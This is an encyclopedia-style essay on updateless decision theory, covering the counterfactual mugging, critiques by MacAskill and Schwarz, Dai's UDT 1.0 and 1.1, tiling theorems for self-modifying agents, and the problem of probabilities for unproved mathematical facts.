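# Updateless decision theory and the learning of logical facts

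## Why commit to a choice before learning the facts

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), a theory of rational choice, an agent should act as it would have wanted to commit to acting before it learned anything. According to LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025), Wei Dai invented the theory and first described it in a 2009 post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence where much of the later work has also appeared. The theory has a clear meaning for an agent that knows all of logic and mathematics and only has to find out what the world is like. Real reasoners also learn mathematics, by calculating and proving things, and decision theorists disagree about whether anyone can be updateless about mathematical facts.

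A single gamble brings out most of the reasons for wanting to be updateless, and it takes a little standard theory to state.

### Choosing under uncertainty

The dominant account of choice under uncertainty is expected utility theory, in which an agent that is unsure what will happen should choose the option with the highest expected utility (Steele and Stefánsson 2020, *Decision theory*). A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and an option's expected utility is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by probability. In the examples below, one dollar is one unit of utility.

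A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts from before the learning in question. When the agent learns a fact, it updates by conditioning, which means ruling out every possibility the fact excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they add to one. For example, an agent that gave heads a probability of 1/2 gives it 1 after seeing heads. An agent is updateful if it chooses by expected utility under its current beliefs, and updateless if it does so under its prior. An updateless agent can still act on what it sees, because it chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make ("umbrella if the sky is grey, no umbrella if it is blue"). It uses the prior only to judge which policy is best.

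Philosophers also disagree about how to weigh the outcomes of an action. Under causal decision theory (CDT), only what the action would cause matters. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent treats its own action as evidence and considers how good the world is likely to be given that action. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, illustrate the difference with a prisoner's dilemma against a twin. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. The twins reason so similarly that they will almost surely make the same choice. A follower of CDT defects because its choice cannot affect the twin's. A follower of EDT cooperates because its cooperation is strong evidence that the twin will cooperate too. In their usual forms, both theories are updateful.

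### The counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which followers of both theories do badly by their own earlier standards. A perfectly honest and reliable predictor, conventionally called Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. (Nesov's version used stakes of $100 and $10,000, with heads and tails swapped.) The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the money.

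| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays when asked | −$10 | +$100 | +$45 |
| Agent that refuses when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying on heads has an expected value of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45. After heads, paying costs $10 and brings nothing. Nesov rules out two other reasons to pay. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect, and it hears of the game only after the coin has landed, so it could not have signed an agreement to pay beforehand.

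An updateful agent refuses to pay. Omega foresees this and would give it nothing on tails, so the agent gets $0 either way. If the agent heard of the game in advance, it would bind itself, for example by signing a contract to pay a third party $50 if it turns Omega down. If the contract costs $5, the agent ends with −$15 on heads and +$95 on tails, an average of $40, which is far better than $0. The contract is worth buying at any price below $45. Once heads comes up, though, the agent would pay almost $10 to cancel it, so a contract it could later buy its way out of would be useless.

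Whether an agent wants to commit to paying depends on its decision theory and on when it can commit. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent. According to LessWrong's reference page, a CDT agent wants to commit to paying only if it can do so before the scan, because a later commitment can't affect Omega's prediction. Once the scan is done, it prefers to refuse, even before it hears the result of the coin toss. An EDT agent would agree to pay at any time until it learns the result, if it believes its choice is correlated with Omega's simulation. The story stipulates this correlation, but an EDT agent could reasonably doubt it.

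An updateful agent can also end up paying if Omega predicts by running a simulation, because an agent that seems to see heads might wonder whether it is the simulation. Suppose it gives that an even chance and cares about the money its real counterpart will receive. Paying then has a 1/2 chance of costing $10 and a 1/2 chance of earning $100, so the expected value is again $45. The usual discussion assumes that the agent is certain that it is the real one and that the coin really landed heads.

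### Consistency, stability and self-recommendation

The mugging is a dynamic choice problem, a kind of problem that philosophers and economists knew about well before Omega. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes such a problem as one in which a series of choices serves someone badly although each choice seems to serve them well. Impatience is a familiar cause. Someone who finds $100 in a week as good as $200 in two weeks may much prefer the $200 when both dates are a year further off, and so will plan to wait for the $200 but then take the $100. Their ranking of the rewards changes as the dates approach. In the mugging, however, the agent values money equally throughout and only its information changes, so fixing its preferences would not help.

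Writers on the subject often run together three properties that an agent or a theory may have here.

An agent is dynamically consistent if it never departs from a plan it has adopted unless something happens that the plan did not cover. It is reflectively stable if it does not want to replace any or all of its way of making decisions, so it has no interest in contracts, pills or rewritten code that would change it. A decision theory is self-recommending if an agent that uses it to choose a theory finds that same theory among the permissible choices.

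An agent can be dynamically consistent without being reflectively stable, as in the standard example of "sophisticated" choice. A naive planner in the mugging resolves before the toss to pay, and then refuses. A sophisticated planner reasons backwards. It predicts that it will refuse after heads, so it rules out the plan to pay and adopts the best remaining one, which is to refuse and collect nothing. It follows this plan, but it would still give up to $45 for a device that forced it to pay on heads, because the device would make the better plan feasible. LessWrong's reference page calls an agent dynamically inconsistent if, when offered an early commitment, it would sometimes prefer a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. The sophisticated planner is inconsistent by that definition but consistent as philosophers use the term. The disagreement is only about terminology,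 but it makes some exchanges about UDT hard to follow.

A theory can also recommend itself to an agent that is not reflectively stable. Suppose an updateful agent expects one counterfactual mugging and also expects to meet an eccentric who fines every follower of UDT $1,000. If it has to choose between whole theories, it keeps the one it has, but it would still buy the contract that makes it pay Omega. Whether a theory recommends itself therefore depends on what the agent expects to meet and which alternatives it has. Even when the theory does recommend itself, the agent may still want to change some of the choices it would make.

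An updateless agent in the mugging doesn't need the contract, because it wants to pay before the toss and still pays after heads. The closest earlier idea is "resolute" choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in 1990. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out, even through a step it would not choose if it were starting afresh at that point. Readers of McClennen disagree about what resoluteness is. Some take it to be an ability to bind oneself inwardly, which some people may lack. Others take it to be a view about which facts bear on a choice, including the plan one is already carrying out. On either reading, a resolute chooser must have made a plan. Nesov's agent never made one, because nobody told it about the game beforehand. If it is updateless, it follows the plan it would have made.

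The same structure arises without a predictor. Alice warns Bob that if he steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up, even though doing so would leave her worse off. Bob steals a small amount anyway. At that point, revenge would only lower Alice's utility. Her threat is therefore irrational in standard game theory, where a rational plan must remain best from every point onward, a condition called subgame perfection. But if Bob had known that Alice follows through on her threats, he probably would not have stolen. Under UDT, it can be rational for her to be someone who follows through, as long as thieves rarely test her. Rejecting subgame perfection therefore has consequences well beyond puzzles about coins, whether one finds them attractive or alarming.

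### Whether the best policy settles the best act

Many philosophers accept the arithmetic but still think the agent should keep its $10. They distinguish the best policy from the best act. In their view, it is good to be an agent that pays, and if a pill would turn someone into such an agent, they should take it before the toss. But it does not follow that paying is the right act after the coin lands heads, just as a particular outburst can be unwise even if a reputation for rage is useful.

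MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, gives the most developed version of this objection. He criticizes functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT set out by Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) in *Functional Decision Theory*, in which an agent asks what would happen if the procedure it is running had a different output. MacAskill proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that is certain what state the world is in, and certain what each action will yield, should take the action that yields the most. In the mugging, once the coin has landed heads, the agent is certain of this outcome and knows that refusing yields $0 and paying yields −$10, so under this principle it should refuse.

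His example is more violent. An agent must take one of two boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn it to death; Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she foresaw that it would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she has left a note to say that she foresaw Right, so that the bomb is there. Functional decision theory tells the agent to take Left. Seen in advance the policy is cheap, since it saves $100 in every case except one in 10²⁴, and on those odds it pays for anyone who values avoiding that death at less than about $10²⁶. Seen from in front of the bomb it is, for MacAskill, plainly absurd. (One reader of MacAskill's critique noticed that the case is underdescribed. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, then the real one, seeing a bomb, can infer that the predictor erred, and UDT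 too says to take Right. The case bites only if the simulation faced the bomb as well.)

MacAskill's diagnosis uses a distinction from ethics between a criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, and a decision procedure, which an agent should follow in practice. CDT and EDT are criteria for acts, whereas the claim that certain agents "get more utility" is about procedures, so on his reading a follower of CDT can accept it. She can judge acts, characters and rules by their effects, and conclude that the right sort of person cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right act is to defect. Abram Demski, a researcher who has written at length on UDT, reports from conversation that the philosopher Daniel Herrmann holds a similar view.

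Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, objects to functional decision theory with a case of blackmail. In Schwarz (2018), *On Functional Decision Theory*, someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. A functional decision theorist refuses, because people who refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz answers that this person has received one, and that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He thinks how a situation came about is irrelevant to the right choice within it. He also doubts that there is any neutral sense in which one kind of agent fares better. Agents who pay do better among those already facing the blackmailer, while refusers may do better over whole lives. But he regards the comparison of whole lives as an engineer's question about what kind of agent to build. An engineer could also build an agent with such a strong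 sense of pride that it would rather bring the blackmailer down than submit, and this agent would refuse while maximising expected utility in the ordinary way.

In the mugging, whether payers or refusers do better depends on how we measure success. If a thousand payers and a thousand refusers play the game, the payers collect about $45,000 in total and the refusers collect nothing. But if we count only the cases in which someone has a decision to make, every refuser does $10 better than every payer. Schwarz prefers the second test, which looks at results across many decision problems "no matter how these problems came about". He admits that he cannot prove this test is better, or that his verdict on blackmail is correct.

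### Putting the procedure into the problem

Demski replies that the second test rests on too thin an idea of what a decision problem is. In a short version of this reply, in the discussion under MacAskill's critique, he argued that nobody should state a decision problem without having in mind some definite way of getting agents into it, which he called the problem's construction. The description of the bomb mentions a predictor and her error rate, so it already implies other ways things could have gone, and one may insist on scoring agents over all of them.

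In the same exchange, MacAskill objected that an agent guided by its prior would choose badly at lunch. If it had expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, it would have to order avocado even after tasting both and preferring hummus. Demski answered that the agent uses its prior to rank policies, and that "take whichever you turn out to like" ranks above "take avocado regardless". In most situations, the best policy is to respond to evidence exactly as an updateful agent would. The best policy differs from updateful behavior when something in the world depends on what the agent would have done had it seen something else.

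Demski has since worked the reply out in more detail. What philosophers usually call a decision problem he calls a decision-point, which is a state of belief together with a set of available actions. A decision procedure takes a decision-point and returns an action. He reserves "decision problem" for something that takes a whole procedure and returns a world, possibly with some randomness. It may run the procedure at several decision-points, including ones that exist only in a predictor's imagination. The mugging fits this format. A coin is tossed, and the procedure is run on the decision-point of seeing heads and being asked for $10. If it returns "pay", the agent loses $10 on heads and receives $100 on tails. Any procedure can be evaluated this way, and the average result is $45 for those that pay and $0 for those that refuse.

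Some well-known decision problems describe situations that some agents could never face. In the Smoking Lesion, a genetic defect causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless and the agent would enjoy it, so an agent that follows CDT smokes. But if everyone in the population follows CDT and shares the agent's tastes, they all smoke, with or without the defect, and the correlation that defines the problem disappears. The agent must then disbelieve the statistics or conclude that they do not apply to it. The case still looks flawless as a decision-point, because the beliefs obey every axiom. Demski concludes from this that decision-points are the wrong unit of analysis, because they do not distinguish problems an agent could actually face from those it could not, and it is odd to fault a procedure for what it does in a situation it can never be in.

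Demski draws that line by requiring calibration, and this part of his argument is less secure. One version requires that whenever the problem consults the procedure, the beliefs it supplies match the problem's true probabilities given the observation. The mugging meets this standard, since an agent shown heads is certain of heads, and UDT is optimal by this standard. A stricter version requires the beliefs to match the frequencies over all consultations, including imagined ones. Half of the consultations in the mugging happen on tails, when Omega imagines the agent, so a calibrated agent must give an even chance to being imaginary. It then pays for the same reason as the agent that suspected it was a simulation, and it doesn't need to be updateless. Demski leans towards the looser standard because it is more general, though he allows that the two may be equally expressive.

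Even under the looser standard, the conclusion needs one more premise, that average performance over the problem is what counts. Schwarz denies this, and he can consistently do so under the new definition. Demski does make the disagreement more precise, and he poses some challenge to anyone who gives advice for a situation without saying how its recipient could have got there.

Demski has a further argument against treating policy and act as separate questions. An agent in nature, he argues, is a large collection of decisions held together by common purposes, and good advice should not set its parts against each other. An agent that pays $5 for a contract before the toss and would pay $9 to escape it afterwards is in conflict with itself. But he does not think this settles the mugging either. An agent might care only about the real world, whichever world that proves to be, and treat the result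 of the toss as part of finding out what it cares about. Such an agent could refuse Omega without inner conflict. Demski describes this picture as not fully worked out.

### Where the prior comes from

Demski also concedes a drawback. Each suitably calibrated problem has a best policy, but no single updateless procedure is best for all of them, because the agent needs a prior to find the policy and the problem does not specify one. CDT and EDT, when updateful, need only the agent's current beliefs (plus some causal information for CDT), whereas an updateless agent also needs the beliefs it started from.

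The verdict in the mugging depends on the agent's starting beliefs. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a 2009 LessWrong post, traces the two probabilities of one half in the advance calculation to Omega's statement that the coin was fair. A reader commenting on Nesov's post invented a rival, No-mega, who rewards exactly those agents that would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega pays $100, and let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth 45(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 100p, so paying is better only when p is below 9/29, or about 0.31. An agent standing in front of Omega knows that it has not met No-mega, but if it is updateless, it still follows the policy that this calculation favors. Almost nobody expects a No-mega, so the example does little to weaken the case for paying. But it shows that an updateless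 agent with strange starting beliefs will act strangely even after it has learned better.

For a coin, the choice of prior is not very troubling. How the coin lands is an empirical fact, so someone who knew every theorem would still have to look. That remains true even if physics determined the toss long ago, as Nesov allows, because an agent could know all of mathematics and still lack the measurements. The natural prior to go back to is what a well-informed agent would believe before seeing the coin.

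A logical fact is a truth fixed by mathematics or by the definition of a computation, such as whether the millionth digit of pi is even. An agent can learn it by calculation alone. The standard rules of probability give every such truth a probability of 1 from the beginning, so an agent whose prior obeyed them would have nothing to learn about pi and no earlier state of ignorance from which to commit. A real agent that has not done the calculation is unsure, and may well bet on the digit at even odds. Those odds break the standard rules, so conditioning, which presupposes the rules, cannot describe how the agent learns the answer. Because the digit was always settled, the agent can only go back to earlier stages of its own thinking, at each of which it already knew some mathematics and not the rest. If Omega uses the digit in place of the coin, "what you would have committed to before you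 learned anything" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which stage to go back to.

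## How updateless decision theory chooses

Wei Dai faced the problem of mathematical ignorance as soon as he wrote the theory down, because he described the agent as a computer program and the effects of its choice as facts about computations. His rule for choosing is short, but one component, which he assumed, provides most of what the rule needs to work.

### The agent as a program

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with access to its own source code, S. Its input, X, is a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data. It must return a string, Y, which is its decision. To choose well, it needs to know what would follow if S, given X, returned Y rather than some other string, Z.

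Some of these consequences are computational. If a larger program runs S on X as one of its steps, that step returns Y, and one can trace the effects through the rest of the program. Other consequences are logical. A program might contain no copy of S but have a different routine that always gives the same output as S, or always gives the first bit of S's output. The choice of Y then also determines that routine's output. Omega's forecast in the counterfactual mugging can depend on the agent's answer in this way, so Dai's agent doesn't have to ask whether its act causes the forecast.

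Dai connects computations to ordinary choices by treating the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. Preferences about the world become preferences about how that program runs. An agent that is unsure which universe it lives in has a list of candidate programs and a utility function over what happens in all of them together. If it cares about each program independently of the others, its preferences reduce to a probability for each program and a utility for each way the program might run. The probabilities serve as the agent's prior. Dai suggested that the list should by default include every mathematical structure, since nobody can rule out that all of them physically exist.

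He writes the counterfactual mugging as a few lines of code that run once for each side of the coin. On heads, the code runs S on "heads" and subtracts the money if S returns "give". On tails, it runs Omega's prediction routine on S and adds the prize if the routine predicts "give". The agent weights the two runs equally and keeps those weights when the input "heads" arrives. It never has to condition on the input, which only identifies which of its outputs the agent is now choosing. The agent can ignore any program that never runs S on that input and does not otherwise depend on the output, because that program contributes the same amount whatever the agent does.

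An agent can seldom trace everything that depends on its output, because that would take a great many calculations. Dai therefore supposes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which takes a proposed output and returns a probability for each way the programs might run. In the mugging with stakes of $10 and $100, let r be the probability that Omega forecasts payment if the agent's answer to heads is to pay, and let s be the probability of that forecast if its answer is to refuse. Paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100r, and refusing is worth 0.5 × 100s, so the agent pays when r exceeds s by more than 0.1. Finding r and s is the hard part, because each is a probability for the result of one definite computation, given an assumption about the result of another.

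Dai did not say how to find these probabilities. He called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem, and described even the use of expected utility for it as a temporary placeholder. McAllister restates the theory precisely in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. To specify an agent, one must supply its possible inputs and outputs, the possible histories of each program, a utility function, and a function M that serves as the mathematical intuition. The only constraints on M are that its values be non-negative and add up to one for each input and output. M could therefore ignore theorems that the agent has already proved, and a suitable choice of M could make nearly any action come out best. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) remark in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that UDT still has no formal definition, which makes it hard to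 compare with related theories. McAllister's statement is formal, but it does not include the theory of logical uncertainty that UDT needs.

### One answer at a time, or the whole policy

Dai's first version of the theory is now called UDT 1.0. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write its rule in the more familiar language of priors. On observation o, the agent picks the available action a that maximises

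E(utility | I answer o with a),

where E is an average under the prior and the vertical bar means "given that". An updateful follower of EDT would also condition on having observed o, and UDT 1.0 drops that condition. The supposition "I answer o with a" makes sense to the agent because it has not yet worked out what it will do. (How it should reason about answers that it will in fact never give is a separate and harder problem.)

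Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, picks the policy π that maximises

E(utility | my policy is π),

and then looks up what π prescribes for o. The maximisation doesn't depend on the input at all, so, as McAllister notes, an agent that remembers the result never has to calculate expected utility again.

MacDermott and colleagues show that an agent that compares whole policies is updateless only if it also stops conditioning on what it has observed. An agent that first conditions on heads and then compares policies still refuses to pay Omega.

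The two versions of UDT can lead to different choices when an agent has to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an experimenter offers an agent a red button and a green button. After the agent presses one, the experimenter erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and offers the buttons again. The agent knows throughout that it will get $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

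UDT 1.0 chooses a response to each observation separately, and "first turn" and "second turn" are different observations. Suppose that on the second turn its prior gives probability q to having pressed green on the first, whatever it does now. Pressing green then has an expected value of $10q and pressing red $5(1 − q), so green is better only if q is above 1/3. If q is below 1/3, and on the first turn the agent gives an equally low probability to pressing green on the second, it presses red both times and collects $5, so its prediction that it would press red is correct. UDT 1.1 compares the four policies directly. Pressing green twice yields $10, pressing red twice yields $5, and the two mixed policies yield nothing, so it presses green twice whatever it expected to do.

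UDT 1.0 would also get this right if nobody told it which turn it was on, because both turns would present the same observation and one answer would settle both. The problem arises only when the agent can tell its situations apart and its answers to them are loosely connected under its prior. It can arise even if only one of the situations occurs. The reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a version in which the agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. UDT 1.0 can end up taking the $10.

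Dai found the fault in 2010 with a case in which no belief about how two copies' choices are related seems to help the agent. Omega copies the agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and asks each to choose A or B. Each receives $10 if they choose differently. If copy 1 believes that its choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses A, then by symmetry its choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options look worthless. If it instead believes that copy 2 always does the opposite, A and B look equally good. It may as well choose A, but copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A. UDT 1.1 lists the four ways of assigning letters to numbers and takes the first of the two that tie for best. Both copies run the same code and break the tie in the same way, so they select the same assignment, and they choose differently because each looks up its own number.

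UDT 1.0 would succeed here if its intuition made copy 1 sure that copy 2 chooses B, and copy 2 sure that copy 1 chooses A. But someone would have to supply those beliefs, which already contain the solution. UDT 1.1 finds the solution from the payoffs. It relies on the copies having the same code and the same preferences, and Dai did not claim that it extends to agents that differ in either.

### Learning without updating

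Dai uses an urn to show how closely an updateless agent can match one that updates. The urn holds five red and five white balls, which are drawn one at a time without replacement. The agent sees each ball drawn, and before each draw it states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score for the draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color drawn, and it tries to maximize its average total score over all possible orders of the balls.

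Suppose a particular sequence of draws has left r red and w white balls. The policy's prediction at that point affects the score only in orders that begin with that sequence, and the next ball is red in a fraction r/(r + w) of those orders. The average logarithmic score is highest when the prediction equals this fraction. The best policy therefore assigns red a probability of 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, 3/8 after two, and 0 once all five reds have been drawn. Conditioning would produce the same numbers, so anyone watching the agent would conclude that it was updating.

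Demski and colleagues state the general condition under which this happens. The possibilities are divided into branches, one for each thing the agent might observe. The prior expected utility of answering o with a is the sum, over all branches, of the branch's probability times the expected utility within it, both given that answer. If the answer to o affects neither the probability of any branch nor the expected utility in any branch other than o's, the sums for any two answers differ only in the term for o. The agent therefore ranks the answers by their expected utility in that branch, as an updateful agent would.

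The urn meets both parts of the condition. The counterfactual mugging fails the second, because the agent's answer on heads changes what it receives on tails. Transparent Newcomb fails the first. In this problem, an agent faces two transparent boxes, one of which holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the other if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing it full, would take only that box. An updateful agent that sees the million takes both boxes, since that gains it another $1,000. But an agent with a policy of taking both sees the million only 1% of the time and leaves with $11,000 on average. An agent with a policy of taking only the full box sees the million 99% of the time and averages $990,010, counting the $1,000 it collects when the million is missing.

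### A mugging with evidence

Demski and colleagues also vary the mugging so that the agent sees evidence about the coin before Omega makes its request. Omega picks a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, shows the agent some demonstration flips, and then makes the official flip. The terms are otherwise the same. The right policy depends on which imagined situation Omega considers when the official flip lands tails.

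Here e is the flips the agent has seen, p(e) is their prior probability, and h is the probability of heads given e. If the coin's bias is uniformly distributed, then after n flips with k heads, h is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

Suppose first that Omega holds the demonstration flips fixed and asks what the agent would have done after those same flips if the official flip had been heads. A policy of paying after e then costs $10 when heads follows e and earns $100 when tails does. It adds p(e) × (100(1 − h) − 10h) = p(e) × (100 − 110h) to the agent's prior expected utility. This is positive when h is below 10/11 and negative when h is above it. So the agent should estimate the coin's bias from the flips, as an updateful agent would, and pay unless heads is very likely. After nine heads in nine flips, h is exactly 10/11 and the agent is indifferent, and a tenth head makes it refuse.

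Now suppose that on tails Omega ignores the flips it showed. It calculates the total probability that the agent would pay, across all the flips it might have shown, and gives the $100 with that probability. Paying after e still costs $10 whenever e precedes heads, but it now raises the chance of receiving the $100 by p(e) in every tails case. Since the average coin is fair, tails has a prior probability of 1/2, and the policy of paying after e adds p(e) × (50 − 10h) to the expected payoff in dollars. This is always positive because h cannot exceed 1, so the agent should pay regardless of which flips it has seen.

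| Demonstration flips | h | Value of paying if Omega holds the flips fixed (100 − 110h) | Value of paying if Omega averages over flips (50 − 10h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | $45.00 | $45.00 |
| 3 tails | 1/5 | $78.00 | $48.00 |
| 3 heads | 4/5 | $12.00 | $42.00 |
| 9 heads | 10/11 | $0.00 | $40.91 |
| 10 heads | 11/12 | −$0.83 | $40.83 |

(The values leave out the common factor p(e), which does not affect whether to pay.)

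Demski and colleagues explain the second result by calling the flips irrelevant and treating the official flip as fair. The verdict is right at these stakes, but the calculation above doesn't fully support the explanation, because the flips are still evidence of how likely the agent is to bear the cost. If Omega asked for $60, the value would be 50 − 60h, and the agent should refuse once h passed 5/6, although it would pay $60 in the original mugging with a fair coin. The flips would not affect the decision at all if Omega weighted each imagined set by how likely it is to come before heads. Paying after e would then add p(e) × 90h, which is positive for any evidence, and the value would stay positive at any price below $100.

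With that qualification, the rule they draw from the example holds. The agent should respond to information as if it had updated on it when Omega's imagined version of the agent has that information too. If Omega holds the flips fixed, what the agent does after one set of flips doesn't affect what it receives after another, so it can treat each set separately and use the bias it has learned. It still doesn't update on the official flip, because its answer to heads affects its reward on tails. The agent doesn't need a separate rule for deciding which evidence to use, because it maximises expected utility under a single prior throughout. That prior has to include a correct account of how Omega decides.

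### Whether the agent would rewrite itself

Demski and colleagues also try to prove that an updateless agent is reflectively stable. They call this tiling, because a stable agent's properties repeat over time as a tile repeats across a floor. Löb's theorem, which limits how far a formal system can prove its own proofs reliable, was an obstacle for earlier work on tiling, which dealt with agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard. Agents that reason with probabilities avoid that obstacle. Demski and colleagues knew of no published tiling theorem for UDT, and they offer three, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

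In their model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to give particular answers to particular observations. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, if the action is a robot rewiring its circuits with a soldering iron, the counterpart is the robot pretending to do so. Any policy that includes self-modification has an effective policy, in which the agent takes the counterpart action instead and voluntarily gives the answers that the modification would have forced.

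The first theorem shows that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. It assumes fairness, which means that policies with the same effective behavior have the same expected utility. A fair world may punish an agent for walking east but not for being written in C++. Some such condition is necessary because an environment could otherwise punish agents for staying as they are, as the eccentric who fines followers of UDT does. Given fairness, any self-modifying policy has an effective policy that does just as well without self-modification, so no self-modifying policy can be strictly better than all the others.

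The paper treats this result as unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 settles every answer in one calculation, so an earlier self never has to trust a later one. A capable agent also couldn't work this way. An agent that watches ten coin flips before choosing between two actions has 1,024 possible observations and 2¹⁰²⁴ policies to compare, a number with 309 digits. Real agents have to do new reasoning when a situation arises. A useful theorem should therefore let the agent trust its later choices without predicting them, a requirement that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the Vingean principle in 2013. UDT 1.0 looks more promising because it chooses one answer while uncertain about the others.

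The second theorem covers UDT 1.0 and adds a coordination assumption: if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of that policy's answers, judged on its own, must look at least as good as the actual answer. The red and green button problem violates this assumption, because an agent that presses red twice would do better to press green twice, yet green looks worse than red at each turn. Suppose the assumption holds, but at some observation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every ordinary one. By fairness, its effective policy is as good as its actual policy, so by coordination the effective policy's answer to that observation must look at least as good as the self-modifying action. That answer is an ordinary action, which contradicts the supposition.

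This agent trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that its separate decisions already look good to it. The authors call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", and in the third theorem they try to have the agent reason about its own procedure instead. It has five assumptions:

- Each self-modifying action changes exactly one answer, to some other observation, and cannot force further self-modification.
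- Self-modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to self-modify would be if the agent were going to give the forced answer anyway.
- The agent is certain that each of its answers will be whichever one UDT 1.0 selects, though it need not know which answer that is.
- It is certain that the answer that looks best for the other observation on its own is also part of the best pair of answers to the two observations.
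- If it supposes only that it will give the other observation "whichever answer belongs to the best pair", it expects at least as much utility as if it supposed that answer by name. The authors call this Faith in Joint Argmax ("argmax" being the option that maximises some quantity).

The proof shows that an action now that forces the agent's answer to a later observation is never strictly better than the best ordinary action now with the later choice left open. By the second assumption, the forcing action is worth the same as an ordinary action now together with that answer later, and this pair can't be worth more than the best pair. By the fifth, the agent expects to do at least as well as the best pair if it acts well now and later gives whichever answer belongs to that pair. By the fourth, it can replace this description of its later answer with "whichever answer looks best on its own".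 By the third, it already knows that its later answer will fit the new description, so supposing so doesn't change the value, which is therefore that of the best ordinary action now with the later choice left open.

The agent in this proof trusts a later choice that it cannot predict, but the limits on self-modification are severe. The authors expect to loosen these limits but think some will remain for agents that learn, since no agent can observe in a finite time the results of changing infinitely many of its answers. Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) reports a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, which drops the special class of self-modifying actions and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski considers it an incremental improvement.

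Faith in Joint Argmax is harder to accept. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Suppose a chess program can either commit to a move now or search the position first. It estimates the value of a certain knight move at 10. From its past record, it estimates the value of whichever move its search would return at 6. It would therefore prefer to commit to the knight move now, even if the search would have returned that same move. The assumption rules this out by requiring the second estimate to be at least 10.

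A reasoner with unlimited computing power would satisfy this condition automatically, because it would already know what the search returns. But which action is best under a given prior and utility function is a logical fact, and a bounded agent is uncertain about it until it has done the calculation. Knowing the value of the best action in advance means knowing much of what that calculation would reveal, so the theorem assumes much of the mathematical knowledge that a real agent lacks. The proof also has the agent form expectations about its own expectations. A known method lets a system of probabilities describe itself without contradiction, but no real machine could compute it.

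*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed note on a personal research site, claims that a weaker assumption is enough. Under this assumption, the agent may undervalue its later choices, as long as the error shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns. Early on, before it has learned how far to trust its own calculations, such an agent could still want to restrict its later choices.

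## How a bounded reasoner can learn mathematical facts

Dai assumed that his agent could attach sensible probabilities to the results of calculations it had not done. Standard probability theory rules out such an agent, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then that claim is a theorem, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that anyone who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

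An agent that is certain of every logical truth is called logically omniscient. Nobody is, and it seems harsh to call people irrational for falling short. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives the example of a first-year student drawing up a truth table for the formula ((p → q) → p) → p. The formula is true whatever p and q are, but the student can reasonably doubt it at the start and grow more confident with each row.

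### Why the requirement is hard to drop

The obvious remedy is to let an agent ignore an implication until it has proved it. This leaves open what probability the agent should give the digit in the meantime, and it gives up one of the main arguments for using probabilities.

That argument concerns Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one, given its probabilities, but that together lose money in every possible world. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that probabilities are irrational if they expose an agent to a Dutch book, and any probabilities that break the standard rules do. Suppose an agent gives "the digit is a 7" a probability of 1/10. It will accept 20 cents for a promise to pay $1 if the digit is a 7. If the digit is in fact a 7, it is a 7 in every logically possible world, so the agent loses 80 cents in all of them. The bookie only has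 to look up the digit. A parallel argument, based on accuracy instead of money, also implies that the agent is irrational.

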